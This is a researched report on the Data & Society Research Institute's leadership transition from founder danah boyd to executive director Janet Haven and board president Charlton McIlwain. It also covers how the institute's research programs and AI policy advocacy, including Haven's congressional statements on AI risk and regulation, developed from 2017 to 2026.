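# The leadership transition at Data &amp; Society from danah boyd to Janet Haven

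## The founding of the institute and the appointment of Janet Haven in 2017

The Data & Society Research Institute is an independent nonprofit organisation in New York that studies how data, automation and artificial intelligence affect society. The technology researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2013 and launched it publicly the following year. In September 2017 Janet Haven, who had been directing its programs, became executive director, the paid head of staff, while boyd remained president of the board until 2022. Haven still holds the job, according to her Data & Society staff profile, *Janet Haven*. Most public information about the change comes from the institute's announcements and interviews with the two women. The institute's tax returns provide a partial check.

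### Twelve fellows in a borrowed room

When she started the institute, boyd was a researcher at Microsoft Research, known for her studies of teenagers on social media. She told the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, that individual researchers had been doing good work at separate institutions and in separate disciplines, and that she started the institute to "knit this diverse network together" and give it more influence on public debate about technology (ACM, 2022). She also hoped that people who disagreed about how to study a subject such as privacy would find common ground and state clearly where their disagreements came from.

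That recollection dates from nine years later, but it matches what the institute published at the time. Its call for fellows survives in the Internet Research Team's *Call for Fellows* (2013), a repost on a City University of New York site. The call described the institute as a new "think/do tank" and invited researchers, entrepreneurs, activists, journalists and "geeks", among others, to apply. In *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, boyd (2024) recalled that the first event followed on 17 March 2014, with guests from universities, civil society, government and industry.

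Three months later Data & Society (2014) introduced twelve fellows. About half came from outside academic research, including a librarian, an editor at the news site Quartz, an artist who makes maps and an attorney at Microsoft. The others included a sociologist who studied how digital tools enforce laws and rules, a historian of public health and a social scientist working on credit scores. The fellows had their own projects, but the institute also expected them to help set its research agenda in the first year. A decade later, in the programme for its anniversary event, *Foreseeable Futures at 10* (2024), Data & Society described its beginnings as "twelve fellows in a borrowed meeting room".

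Large foundations paid for much of this. In January 2015, Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported MacArthur Foundation grants of $875,000 for work on technology and education and $400,000 for a project on "intelligent systems", meaning software that makes decisions in people's place. Gates, Omidyar and Ford were also funders.

The institute has given two dates for its founding. The anniversary programme gives 2014, while an announcement about its board (Data & Society, 2022) traces the organisation to an idea boyd had in 2013. The earlier year is the better founding date, since the institute was recruiting fellows by December 2013, before its public launch in 2014.

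### Board president and executive director

American nonprofits divide authority between a board and a staff. Rules vary by state, but New York, where the institute has its office, follows the general pattern. Under state law, the board of directors manages a nonprofit corporation unless its founding certificate provides otherwise, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 701*.

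Nonprofit board members usually stay out of daily activities, but they hire and fire the executive director, engage the auditors and authorise large transactions and new programs, according to the *NYC Good Governance Blueprint* (2020), a guide to running nonprofits. *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop* (Sugarman, 2026), a presentation from the New York Attorney General's office, lists involvement in choosing senior leaders and periodically reviewing their performance as part of a board member's legal duty of care.

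The executive director runs the organisation, manages its staff and answers to the board. The board president leads the board and so has a large say in choosing the executive director and judging her performance, but only the board as a whole can appoint or dismiss her. Data & Society has described its own arrangement in similar terms, listing the board's responsibilities as organisational integrity, strategic direction, financial oversight and guiding the leadership.

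The title "president" makes boyd's case confusing because in many American organisations the president is the chief executive, while in others the president chairs the board and has no part in daily management. New York law allows either. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 713 Officers*, the official text, a board may elect "a chair or president, or both" and may use other titles if its by-laws provide for them. One person may hold most combinations of offices. The main restriction, which appears in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Not-For-Profit Corporation Law*, is that an employee may chair the board only if two-thirds of the entire board approves and records its reasons in writing. This is because an employee who chairs the board would be helping to supervise herself. But boyd took no pay from the institute, and an unpaid founder who heads the board and directs the staff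 does not obviously fall under that rule.

### Who ran the staff from 2014 to 2017

She seems to have done both jobs. The evidence is indirect and starts with the institute's Form 990s, the public annual returns that US nonprofits file with the tax authority. Each return lists directors, officers and the best-paid staff. *Data & Society Research Institute*, a summary of the filings by the news organisation ProPublica, lists the following names for the years around Haven's appointment.

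| Year ending May | boyd's title and pay | Senior paid staff on the return |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | President, $0 | None |
| 2016 | President, $0 | Stacy Abder, director of operations; Janet Haven, director of programs; Seth Young, director of special projects; Mark Latonero, researcher |
| 2017 | President, $0 | Haven, director of programs ($161,930); Abder, director of operations ($124,792); Young, director of special projects ($104,632) |
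| 2018 | President, $0 | Haven, executive director ($153,987); Abder, director of finance and administration ($122,285); Shana Kimball, managing director of research ($109,310) |

The institute's returns list no executive director before the year ending May 2018, so Haven was probably the first person to hold the post. The return for the year ending May 2015 lists only three people, all unpaid board officers: boyd, the technologist Anil Dash as treasurer, and the legal scholar John Palfrey as secretary. The institute paid about $525,000 in wages that year, but the return does not show who directed the employees.

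Notices from the same period describe boyd as the institute's leader. In August 2014 she sent out a job advertisement, *Data & Society is in search of additional Research Assistants* (boyd, 2014), which introduced the institute as "spearheaded by danah boyd". When the University of Southern California announced on a USC website that year that its researcher Mark Latonero had become a fellow, it also described the institute as led by her. In 2016 she was still supervising research directly. New postdocs would spend half their time on an existing project, under its leader, and half on their own research under boyd, according to Data & Society's *Seeking postdoctoral scholars* (2016).

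The best evidence is a job advertisement from just before the appointment, with a deadline of 2 June 2017. Data & Society sought a director of finance and administration who would oversee finance, human resources, legal matters and facilities, "lead day-to-day operations", and report to the institute's "president and founder". Other managers ran programs, research and communications. The head of finance and personnel does not normally report to a board president who keeps to governance. Three months before Haven's promotion, then, boyd was in all likelihood the working head of the staff, with managers under her handling most of the daily business. Abder, already director of operations, is listed on the next return as director of finance and administration.

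This remains an inference, because none of these documents calls boyd the chief executive or shows how much of her week she spent on the institute. She also had a research job at Microsoft throughout. The record doesn't show who handled hiring, payroll and the office from day to day before Abder and Haven joined the list.

### Haven's career before 2017

Haven worked in business and then in philanthropy before joining the institute. After graduating in the mid-1990s, she moved to Central Europe to see the political changes there first-hand, and worked in the region's technology start-ups during the boom at the end of the decade. By the early 2000s she was living in Budapest. She told ACM (2023) that it was becoming apparent that liberal democracy was not inevitable in the region, and that she grew interested in how closely political change and data technologies were connected.

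In 2002 Haven joined the Information Program of the Open Society Foundations (OSF), the grant-making network founded by George Soros, which then ran the program from Budapest. She spent the next 14 years in philanthropy. At first she supported human rights groups and good-government advocates who wanted to use technology in their work. As the harms of data systems became more visible, she turned her attention to the need to govern technology itself. That interest is close to the institute's own subject, and it explains her stated reason for the move, which was to connect social research on technology to policy debates already under way.

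In January 2016, Data & Society announced in *Welcoming Janet Haven* that she would join in February as its first director of programs, with a "key role" in the institute's overall strategy as well as its programs. By September 2017, her title had expanded to director of programs and strategy. According to the institute's return for the year ending May 2017, she was already its highest-paid person.

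### The announcement of 12 September 2017

Data & Society announced Haven's promotion on 12 September 2017, nineteen months after she had started there. During that time she learned the organisation and, according to the board, managed much of its expansion. Accounts that have her going straight from OSF to the top job omit this period. Dash, speaking for the board, praised her "astute stewardship of recent growth". The founder said it was "hard to overstate" what Haven had already done, and credited her with "deep experience in how organizations succeed". Praise is expected in such an announcement, but these two compliments are fairly specific, and both are about management.

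In her statement, Haven said she was proud to "continue the work" of bringing many fields together and testing the hype around new technologies against empirical evidence. She promised a wider range of partners in the coming year, to help build a field of people who would bring values such as privacy and fairness into the development of data technologies. This is recognisably boyd's original ambition of a network across disciplines, with more weight on people who could act on the research.

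The announcement said that Haven would "work closely with" boyd, the "founder and president", who would "continue to focus on governance, outreach, and new research opportunities". It did not list Haven's duties, but if boyd kept those three areas, the inference is that Haven took over the staff, the programs and daily operations. Governance is ordinary work for a board president, but an executive director might well expect to lead on outreach and new research. On paper, at least, boyd therefore kept more than a board president's usual role.

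The word "continue" also makes the change look smaller than it probably was. Someone who read only the announcement could conclude that boyd's role was staying the same while Haven's grew. The job advertisement from a few months earlier makes it look more like one role was being split in two, with Haven taking over management of the staff.

boyd had been president of the board from the start, and she kept that title after 2017. Her profile on the institute's website, Data & Society's *danah boyd*, gives her years as board president as 2013 to 2022, so she did not move to the board to make room for a successor.

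Some accounts put Haven's appointment in 2018. A likely source of the error is Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*, which covers the twelve months from May 2017 and welcomes a "new Executive Director". The same report lists boyd as "Founder and President of the Board", a clearer title than the "president" used in the announcement, and mentions that the institute had begun its first round of strategic planning.

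### Why boyd stepped back

The announcement contained no reason for the change. Five years later, in August 2022, boyd explained it publicly when she told ACM that she was no longer involved in the institute's day-to-day work. "I decided a few years ago to shift back to being a researcher," she said. By then she had spent four years on fieldwork for a book about the 2020 US census, which is consistent with her explanation.

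The date fits boyd's one sentence on the subject less exactly. She did not mention 2017 or Haven's appointment, and "a few years ago" could also mean 2018 or 2019. She also remained part of the institute's program after Haven took over. In the year that the 2017–2018 report covers, boyd led an academic workshop on qualitative methods for studying technology and spoke at a public event about media manipulation, one of the institute's main research subjects at the time. Her sentence is compatible with two sequences of events. She may have decided to return to research before September 2017 and handed over the staff for that reason. Or she may have handed over first, as a sensible step for a growing organisation, and decided about her own career once somebody else was running it.

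## The handover of the board from danah boyd to Charlton McIlwain, 2022 to 2023

Haven took over managing the staff when she was promoted in September 2017, but boyd, the founder, remained president of the board. Haven therefore answered to a board led by boyd for the next five years. In October 2022, the board chose Charlton McIlwain, a professor and vice provost at New York University, as its new president. boyd stayed on as an ordinary member until 1 March 2023.

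The transition took that long because boyd gave up her two roles one at a time. It is unclear whether anyone planned it that way, since neither woman mentioned a timetable in her statements in 2017 or 2022. The arrangement kept the person who knew the institute best available to advise its new manager. It also meant that boyd, who had probably run the staff herself until shortly before, led the board that judged how well Haven was running it. The institute's announcements contain no hint of friction between them, but any friction would be unlikely to appear there.

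### Turnover on the board before the handover

Most of the board had already changed by the time boyd gave up the presidency. In the year to May 2018, its five members were boyd; Catherine Bracy, head of the TechEquity Collaborative, a Californian group concerned with technology and economic inequality; Anil Dash, chief executive of the software company Glitch; Alexander Macgillivray, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States; and Alondra Nelson, a Columbia University sociologist and president of the Social Science Research Council.

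Nelson left first. In February 2021 Data & Society (2021) announced that she was becoming deputy director for science and society at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that McIlwain was joining the board. McIlwain had advised the institute since 2015, and boyd called him a "mentor, problem-solver, and guiding light" from its earliest days. He researches race, digital media and activism, and his book *Black Software* (2019) is about the internet and racial justice. boyd said his perspective would be valuable as the institute began "strategic work about the next phase of the organization".

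Two more members left in January 2022. Macgillivray went to the same White House office, as principal deputy US chief technology officer, and Dash became an adviser after what Data & Society described as an eight-year term. Both new members were investors. Ellen Pao was a former chief executive of the discussion site Reddit and a co-founder of Project Include, a diversity and inclusion nonprofit. Raina Kumra had led investments in technology ethics at the Omidyar Network, worked in the Obama administration and spent more than a decade in advertising. The civil liberties lawyer Cindy Cohn, then executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also joined between mid-2018 and October 2022.

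Two of the three departing members left for government jobs, and the third left at the end of a long term. None of these departures is evidence of a dispute about who should lead the institute. When McIlwain, Pao and Kumra arrived, boyd was still president, and she publicly welcomed all three. Haven later thanked boyd for her "foresight" in assembling the board. Most of the people who chose her successor had therefore joined while boyd was president.

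### The announcement of 4 October 2022

Data & Society announced on 4 October 2022 that the board had "unanimously appointed" McIlwain to lead it, so boyd, the founder, must have supported him if she voted. She had already stepped down as president and had "chosen not to renew" her term as a board member, which ended on 1 March 2023. She therefore served under McIlwain for about five months before becoming an adviser. The board's six members at the time were McIlwain, boyd, Bracy, Cohn, Kumra and Pao.

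In less than twenty months on the board, McIlwain had been its secretary, sat on its audit committee and chaired the search for a director of research, the institute's most senior research post. These roles look like preparation for the presidency, but he may also have held them because a board of six has few people to share the work. No source indicates that anyone had picked him in advance.

All three leaders issued warm statements. McIlwain thanked boyd for "indispensable leadership" in bringing the institute to an important stage in its growth. Haven thanked her for "decade-long board leadership" and called the institute "the organization I am proud to lead today". boyd said that "the bones of the organization are strong" and expressed confidence in McIlwain, the board and Haven's "ongoing stewardship". She said she looked forward to working with McIlwain "as he takes the governance helm".

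In 2017 boyd had kept responsibility for governance, outreach and new research. When she handed over the post five years later, she mentioned only governance, and the institute assigned McIlwain no part in outreach or research. The presidency had probably narrowed to its usual scope while boyd still held it. That fits her interview with ACM two months earlier, in which she called herself simply "a board member".

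Data & Society announced that boyd had chosen not to renew her term but did not explain why, and her own statement is about McIlwain and the future of the institute. She had told ACM about returning to research, but she was explaining why she had left the day-to-day work, and she had combined research with a seat on the board for several years. The institute had just set its strategic priorities through 2024, the tenth anniversary of its launch, so this may have been a convenient time to change presidents, but that does not establish her reason. The announcement also does not give the date of the vote or the length of a board term, or mention any other candidates.

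### Who has sat on the board since 2018

The institute said in October 2022 that the board would keep expanding over the coming year. It recruited more people, but others left, and in June 2026 *Our People*, Data & Society's directory of board and staff, again listed six board members. The table compares the three boards and gives the later position of everyone who left.

| Person | Year to May 2018 | October 2022 | June 2026 |
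|---|---|---|---|
| danah boyd | President | Member, until March 2023 | Adviser |
| Catherine Bracy | Member | Member | Adviser |
| Anil Dash | Member | Adviser | Adviser |
| Alexander Macgillivray | Member | Not on the board | Adviser |
| Alondra Nelson | Member | Not on the board | Adviser |
| Charlton McIlwain | Adviser | President | President |
| Cindy Cohn | Not on the board | Member | Member |
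| Raina Kumra | Not on the board | Member | Secretary |
| Ellen Pao | Not on the board | Member | Treasurer |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Not on the board | Not on the board | Member |
| Felicia Wong | Not on the board | Not on the board | Member |

Nobody from the 2018 board remains on it. The board changed more before boyd left than after. Only she and Bracy remained from the 2018 board by October 2022, whereas four of the six members in October 2022 were still there in 2026.

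Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre on responsible technology at Brown University, joined the board between the October 2022 announcement and September 2024. Two more members followed in 2025. Michelle Miller, director of innovation at Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, joined in March (Data & Society, 2025). She had co-founded Coworker.org, which helps employees organise at work. Felicia Wong, who had led the Roosevelt Institute, an economic policy think tank, for twelve years, joined in September (Data & Society, 2025).

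It is unclear whether Miller is still on the board. The June 2026 directory omits her, although it includes Wong, who joined six months after her. But her Data & Society profile, *Michelle Miller*, still described her as a board member that month, as did her employer's profile, Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Michelle Miller*, in July. She may have left without either profile being updated, or the directory may be wrong.

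The board's expertise changed moderately between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 three of the five members had strong links to technology companies: boyd worked at Microsoft, Dash ran Glitch, and Macgillivray had been Twitter's general counsel. The 2026 board still includes Pao and Kumra, who have experience in technology business and investment, but they serve alongside a civil liberties lawyer, two academics and a specialist in economic policy. Wong and Miller added to the board's knowledge of economic policy and labour, though Bracy, who was on the board in 2018, had already been working on economic inequality.

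The institute seems to have recruited Miller and Wong to carry out plans it already had. Miller said she would help it fulfil an existing "ambition" to work more closely with advocates and labour organisations, and Haven linked Wong's appointment to a strategy the institute had already written. Labour was one of its four research tracks in 2017–2018, so having a labour expert on the board in 2025 did not mark a new interest. The institute may also have had a more practical reason for choosing Wong, who had quadrupled the Roosevelt Institute's budget. McIlwain and Haven both praised her experience in building institutions.

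Biographies also don't record how members voted, how closely they questioned Haven or whether they ever overruled her. Learning that would require board minutes or a frank interview with a former member.

### boyd after March 2023

When boyd left the board, she gave up her formal authority over Haven. Data & Society's *Meet Our Advisors* (2024) listed her as one of twenty advisers in February 2024. Advisers "inform and guide" the executive director and the leadership team in areas such as institutional development, donor relations and policy. That description gives them no power to appoint, dismiss or instruct anyone.

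The adviser role was not reserved for the founder, either. By June 2026 all five members of the 2018 board were advisers, according to *Nuestra red*, the Spanish version of Data & Society's page on its wider network. Advisers have also joined the board, as McIlwain and Wong both did. The founder's informal influence is harder to judge. A founder who knows the funders, the staff and the executive director may well have more influence than the other nineteen advisers, but there is no public evidence either way.

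She has remained publicly involved with the institute. At its tenth-anniversary event in Brooklyn on 26 September 2024, McIlwain gave the welcome, boyd gave a talk titled "Creating a Field", and Haven closed with "Creating Our Future", according to Data & Society's programme.

A month later boyd announced her own move, to Cornell University, in a blog post titled *I'm joining the Cornell faculty!* (boyd, 2024). In it she looked back on almost sixteen years at Microsoft Research, which cover her entire time as board president. She is now the Geri Gay Professor of Communication at Cornell.

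Her research on the 2020 US census became a book, which the University of Chicago Press published in September 2026. Her web page for the book, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, describes it as an ethnography, a study based on spending long periods among the people concerned, in this case the civil servants who had to count some 331 million residents during a pandemic while politicians constrained their budget and interfered with their schedule. She argues that political operatives and others caused many of these difficulties by weakening the government for short-term gain, removing support from it and piling on new requirements. She calls this "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. John Palfrey, who had been secretary of the institute's first board, recommended the book in a blog post, *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found* (Palfrey, 2026).

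While promoting it, boyd made a remark that could confuse anyone trying to date the transition. When Hendrix (2026) asked her in a podcast interview, *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, how she had come to study the census, she mentioned Data & Society as "a research institute that I ran for a decade". Haven had been executive director for more than half of that decade, but the ten years match boyd's time on the board, from 2013 to 2023. She was probably counting her leadership of the board as running the institute. The passing remark is poor evidence that she managed the staff until 2023, though it suggests that she sees herself as having led the institute for the whole period.

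The institute scheduled an online event about the book for 23 September 2026, the day before publication. boyd was to discuss it with the historian Dan Bouk, and Haven was to moderate. The listing in the Social Science Research Council's *Protecting Democracy’s Data* identifies boyd as the institute's founder and Haven as its executive director. UW iSchool (2026), the information school of the University of Washington, also called Haven executive director in a July report on a talk she gave. The latest evidence for McIlwain is from June 2026, when the institute's directory still named him as president of the board. No successor to either has been announced, so Haven and McIlwain still seem to hold the two posts.

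## How research priorities and policy work changed under Haven

The institute was trying to influence policy before Haven became executive director in September 2017, and it still studies most of the same subjects. The bigger changes are that its policy work now has its own staff and that it opposes the power of technology companies more openly.

### Research tracks from 2018 to 2026

In the year to May 2018, Data & Society had four research tracks. Media Manipulation and Disinformation researchers studied how extremists and others exploit search engines, social media and journalists. The labour track, Social Instabilities in Labor Futures, produced *Beyond Disruption*, a report based on interviews with more than 100 ride-hailing and domestic workers who found jobs through apps. Health and Data researchers examined possible bias in "precision medicine", which uses large amounts of personal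 data to tailor treatment. Social Impacts of AI covered the human work behind automated systems and whether human rights law could guide AI.

Haven had been in the job for less than nine months when that year ended, so the four tracks are weak evidence of her own priorities. Data & Society finished its first round of strategic planning in December 2018. It then described itself as having a "dual focus" on research and "targeted field engagement", meaning work with the people who might use the research.

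Haven's priorities are easier to see in the three-year strategy she launched on 21 September 2022. In Data & Society's *Our Critical Moment* (2022), a public letter, she wrote that the strategy focused on "groups and institutions other than big tech": governments, communities and social movements. One main line of research was the Datafied State, the institute's name for governments' growing use of data and automated decisions. Data & Society's *Conversations on The Datafied State* (2022) had introduced it that April as an "emerging research agenda". Another was participation, or who gets a say in how algorithms are designed and overseen. Haven promised an anthology on the Datafied State within a year, but Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024) did not come out until April 2024.

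According to the same letter, a program called Trustworthy Infrastructures would shift the institute's disinformation work from asking how to "solve for" disinformation to studying how communities already make their online lives secure. The institute still did some work on the subject, publishing a report in 2025 on how generative AI helps fraudsters.

Data & Society's *Our 2025–2029 Strategy* lists democracy, workers' power, climate and equity as its four priorities. *Our Research Programs* lists nine programs. The table matches these programs to the 2018 tracks by subject. Most matches are inferences, because the institute has not published a history of its programs.

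| Track in 2017–2018 | Closest current program | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Media Manipulation and Disinformation | Trustworthy Infrastructures | The separate track ended, and a different approach replaced it |
| Social Instabilities in Labor Futures | Labor Futures | Continued under a shorter name |
| Health and Data | Technologies of Health and Care | Continued, with newer work on online therapy and chatbots |
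| Social Impacts of AI | AI on the Ground; Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab; AI Civics | Grew into several programs |
| None | Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability | Grew out of the 2022 strategy |
| None | Democracy in the Age of AI | Includes government use of AI, a Datafied State subject |
| None | Climate, Technology, and Justice | New in January 2025 |

The clearest addition is a climate program, which the *Data and Society project announcement* (2025) presented as a response to the energy demands of AI and other digital technologies. The program's researchers have since studied data centres in Virginia and California, and colleagues have done similar work in Pennsylvania.

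Data & Society's *Our Impact* describes the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's work as the foundation for AI Civics, which began in 2026 with a library partnership and aims to help the public influence local decisions about AI. The lab develops ways to assess how an AI system affects people, and tested them with partners such as the city of San José.

The stated purpose of the research has changed more than its subjects. In 2018 the institute wanted civil society, the media, policymakers and industry to use its findings. Data & Society's *Organizational Strategy* (2025) says the institute wants to "build power toward social, economic, and environmental justice" and shift power away from the technology industry and "tech oligarchs". It also describes the institute's position as "neither anti-tech nor anti-innovation". The two purposes are compatible, but trying to take power from the industry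 puts the institute in a different relationship with it than trying to inform it.

### The creation of a policy team

The 2017–2018 annual report listed "adding legal and sociological arguments" to a Supreme Court privacy case, *Carpenter v. United States*, among the institute's achievements. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Under the "third-party doctrine", people who voluntarily give information to a company cannot reasonably expect it to stay private. Hoffman, Albert and Selbst (2017), in *Data & Society, Fifteen Scholars File Amicus Brief in Pending SCOTUS Case*, explained that the institute thought the doctrine should not apply because carrying a mobile phone was not a meaningful choice. About 95% of Americans had one and needed it for work, family life, health care and emergencies.

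The institute filed that brief on 11 August 2017, a month before Haven's appointment, and boyd was one of the fifteen scholars who joined it. In June 2018 the court ruled 5–4 that the government needs a warrant for seven or more days of such records, according to the Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief*. Dozens of other organisations and experts also gave the court their views, so nobody can say how much this brief influenced the ruling. The institute claimed, accurately, only to have added arguments.

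Data & Society did policy work only occasionally until July 2020, when it advertised for its first policy director (Data & Society, 2020). By then its staff had commented on proposed federal policies, reviewed bills, organised congressional briefings on subjects such as deepfakes, and advised technology companies on product design and content moderation. The new director was to turn these "individual actions into a sustained effort", mostly by "bridging and translating" between researchers and policymakers rather than by direct advocacy.

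Brittany Smith started in the post on 1 February 2021, after ten years at Google's parent company, Alphabet, most recently at its AI laboratory DeepMind. boyd, who was still board president, praised the choice in the announcement (Data & Society, 2021). Brian J. Chen took over in February 2023. He came from the National Employment Law Project, where he had led campaigns for workers' rights, and Data & Society (2023) described him as leading a "policy engagement team". The team could be dated to Smith's arrival in 2021, but it had at least two members by early 2023, when Chen joined Serena Oduro, a policy analyst. In June 2026 the staff directory listed four people under policy engagement, including Haven.

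Researchers collect the evidence, and they and the policy staff turn it into a form that officials can use, such as a policy brief, a formal comment on a regulator's proposal or a briefing for legislators' staff. They may also use it to advise an advocacy group with its own campaign. Officials can also find the research themselves.

### Algorithmic management and the National Labor Relations Board

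As an example of research that reached officials, Haven told ACM in December 2023 that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had issued a memo in November 2022 calling for stronger protection against algorithmic management, "citing our work on this as foundational". The NLRB is the federal agency that protects private-sector employees' right to organise.

Mateescu and Nguyen published an explainer on algorithmic management through Data & Society in February 2019, two years before the institute had a policy director. They defined algorithmic management as a set of tools for managing workers remotely, using data collection and surveillance to fully or partly automate decisions such as which shifts a worker gets. The explainer mainly reviewed existing research on sectors such as retail, services and delivery.

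In *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, a memo dated 31 October, the general counsel, Abruzzo (2022), warned that constant surveillance and a relentless pace of work could stop employees from discussing a union. She proposed that the board presume an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to prevent a reasonable employee from organising. The employer could respond by showing that it had a legitimate business need and no less harmful way to meet it. The board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights. Even if the need outweighed those rights, the employer would normally have to tell its workers what technology it used on them, why, and what it did with the information.

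Abruzzo cited the institute once, in her first footnote, as the source of her definition of algorithmic management. Her evidence of employers' practices came from law journals, newspapers and other research centres, and her legal argument came from the board's earlier decisions. The institute's work was "foundational" in the narrow sense that it defined a central term, but Haven's wording suggests a larger role.

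The practical effect is also uncertain. A general counsel's memo is guidance for the agency's staff, and this one set out what Abruzzo would urge the board to do, which the board could reject. The NLRB's official list, *General Counsel Memos*, shows that the memo was rescinded on 14 February 2025. The definition has outlasted the memo, and Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace relations, has also quoted it.

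### Haven's case for government regulation

Haven's main argument, as she told ACM, is that without government enforcement, companies have good reason to let individuals and society bear the risks of their products. She welcomes voluntary safety measures but thinks regulation has to make causing harm more expensive than preventing it. She sees no reason to treat AI differently from food, transport or energy, where governments already do this.

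She made the same argument in 2023 about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute had called for AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers soon signed the letter. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. They argued that a pause would give society time to adapt and that there were precedents for pausing potentially catastrophic technologies.

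Haven and Jenna Burrell, then the institute's director of research, replied in *AI Harms Are Already Here* that the letter was "a clever bit of rhetoric". They accepted that some signatories had good intentions, but thought those signatories had fallen into the trap of letting the industry set its own standards. Haven and Burrell wanted enforceable rules against harms that were already happening, and suggested starting from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five non-binding principles published in October 2022.

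Their criticism is fair to the letter's main request, which was addressed to the laboratories, but less fair to the letter as a whole, because the signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if a pause could not be arranged quickly. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes their other demands, which included legal liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research and well-resourced institutions to handle economic and political disruption. Both sides wanted more government involvement, and disagreed mainly about whether to begin with the harms of existing systems or the dangers of future ones.

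Haven set out her view of those dangers that December, at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she agreed that such a scenario was "important to take into account" but objected to making it the main concern. She argued that predictions of catastrophe could not be proved or disproved, while there was already evidence of wrongful arrests, biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits. Lawmakers who feared nuclear war had known what nuclear weapons did to people, she said, but there was no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe.

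The nuclear comparison is the weakest part of her case. If lawmakers have to wait for that kind of evidence, they may get it only after a catastrophe. She also placed a machine that attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure in the "realm of thought experiments", and AI systems have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. But her practical proposal doesn't depend on catastrophe being unlikely. Mandatory testing, transparency about training data and the option of not using a system would help with present harms and also reveal new dangers. She gave the example of researchers who tested whether an AI model could help create poisons. Their work also shows that people can gather evidence about at least some catastrophic risks before a disaster, which counts against her claim that these risks are unprovable.

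Haven also criticized AI alignment, the effort to make systems behave as their developers intend. She argued that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose, or with a company's profits at society's expense, and that better engineering will not fix this. This is one reason she wants affected people to take part in governance. She asked Congress to require developers to consult communities from a system's design to its retirement, even where public views conflicted with business interests. She did not explain in the statement who would speak for a community or what should happen when communities disagree.

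One of her concerns, she told ACM, was that debates about regulation, especially those focused on existential risk, were crowding out a wider discussion of automation. She said people kept asking what they could automate instead of what they should.

### Work with government since 2022

In April 2022 the US Secretary of Commerce appointed Haven to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose 27 members came from universities, companies and nonprofits. Its job was to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office on matters such as AI research, jobs and competitiveness. Data & Society (2022) quoted her as wanting "meaningful democratic control over artificial intelligence".

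She served until 2025 and chaired the committee's working group on rights, trust and safety. The committee's first annual report recommended more government support for sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. This is the institute's own approach, and Haven said she was "very pleased" with the recommendation. She may well have argued for it, but the report was the whole committee's work. Members could serve up to two three-year terms, so her departure after about three years looks like the normal end of one term.

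By 2025 the institute was openly criticising the federal government's use of AI. In June its researchers and policy staff submitted a statement to the House Oversight Committee arguing that the government's adoption of AI threatened the rule of law and public trust and could harm millions of Americans, according to Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In her introduction to the report, Haven mentions "congressional testimony", apparently meaning this written statement. The institute published briefs on what it called myths about AI, including the claims that AI makes government more efficient and that Congress should stop states from regulating it. It also gave more attention to state and local government, working with officials in Colorado and California.

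Its December 2025 comment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering how to regulate mental health devices that use generative AI, drew more directly on original research. The institute's researchers had been interviewing people who used chatbots for emotional support, along with therapists, clinicians and developers. They found that people turned to chatbots because they were cheap, always available, seemingly private and nonjudgmental. Users generally already knew they were talking to a machine, and the researchers argued that a notice saying so was not enough protection when a chatbot looks and acts like a therapist. In March 2026 the institute published a brief recommending that states limit how companies design these chatbots and hold them accountable for harm. It is unclear whether the FDA or any state has acted on this advice.

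Data & Society's latest project examines how public policy should shape investment in generative AI. The project is a joint residency with the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a think tank, which announced it on 7 October 2026. The three residents are Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, Danica Yu of the Ford Foundation and Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute. Elizabeth Wilkins, the Roosevelt Institute's president, called for "public, democratic control over this technology rather than private self-regulation", a position almost identical to Haven's. Data & Society board member Felicia Wong used to lead the Roosevelt Institute, which makes her an obvious link between the two organisations, but there is no evidence that she arranged the project.

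### Criticism of the institute's politics

InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the institute as a "left-of-center" organisation that "promotes censorship of online speech" and applies critical race theory to technology. The profile still names boyd as president of the board, so at least part of it is out of date.

The censorship charge rests mainly on two texts from 2017, both published before Haven became executive director. In a January essay on the institute's blog, Alice Marwick asked whether online free speech should have limits. According to InfluenceWatch, she worried that defending free speech "above all other values" could help white nationalists, and suggested that the United States could benefit from approaches like those of Canada and Britain. Those countries restrict hate speech more than the United States does, so the essay is some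 evidence that Marwick favoured tighter limits, but it was her opinion and not institute policy. The other text, a May report by Marwick and Rebecca Lewis, is about media manipulation. InfluenceWatch objects that the institute's work on misinformation focuses almost entirely on the far right. That may be a reasonable complaint about balance, but studying misinformation is not the same as calling for its removal.

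"Promotes censorship" is too strong a description of the institute's record, though there is better evidence for the charge than InfluenceWatch cites. The institute's researchers advised companies on content moderation, which includes decisions about what to take down, and Marwick is now its director of research. But the 2022 strategy moved away from trying to fix disinformation, and in *Carpenter* the institute wanted to limit the government's power to track people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Privacy Advocates Advise Supreme Court to Protect Phone Location Data* shows that that group and the Cato Institute, both libertarian, wanted the same, though they argued from property rights.

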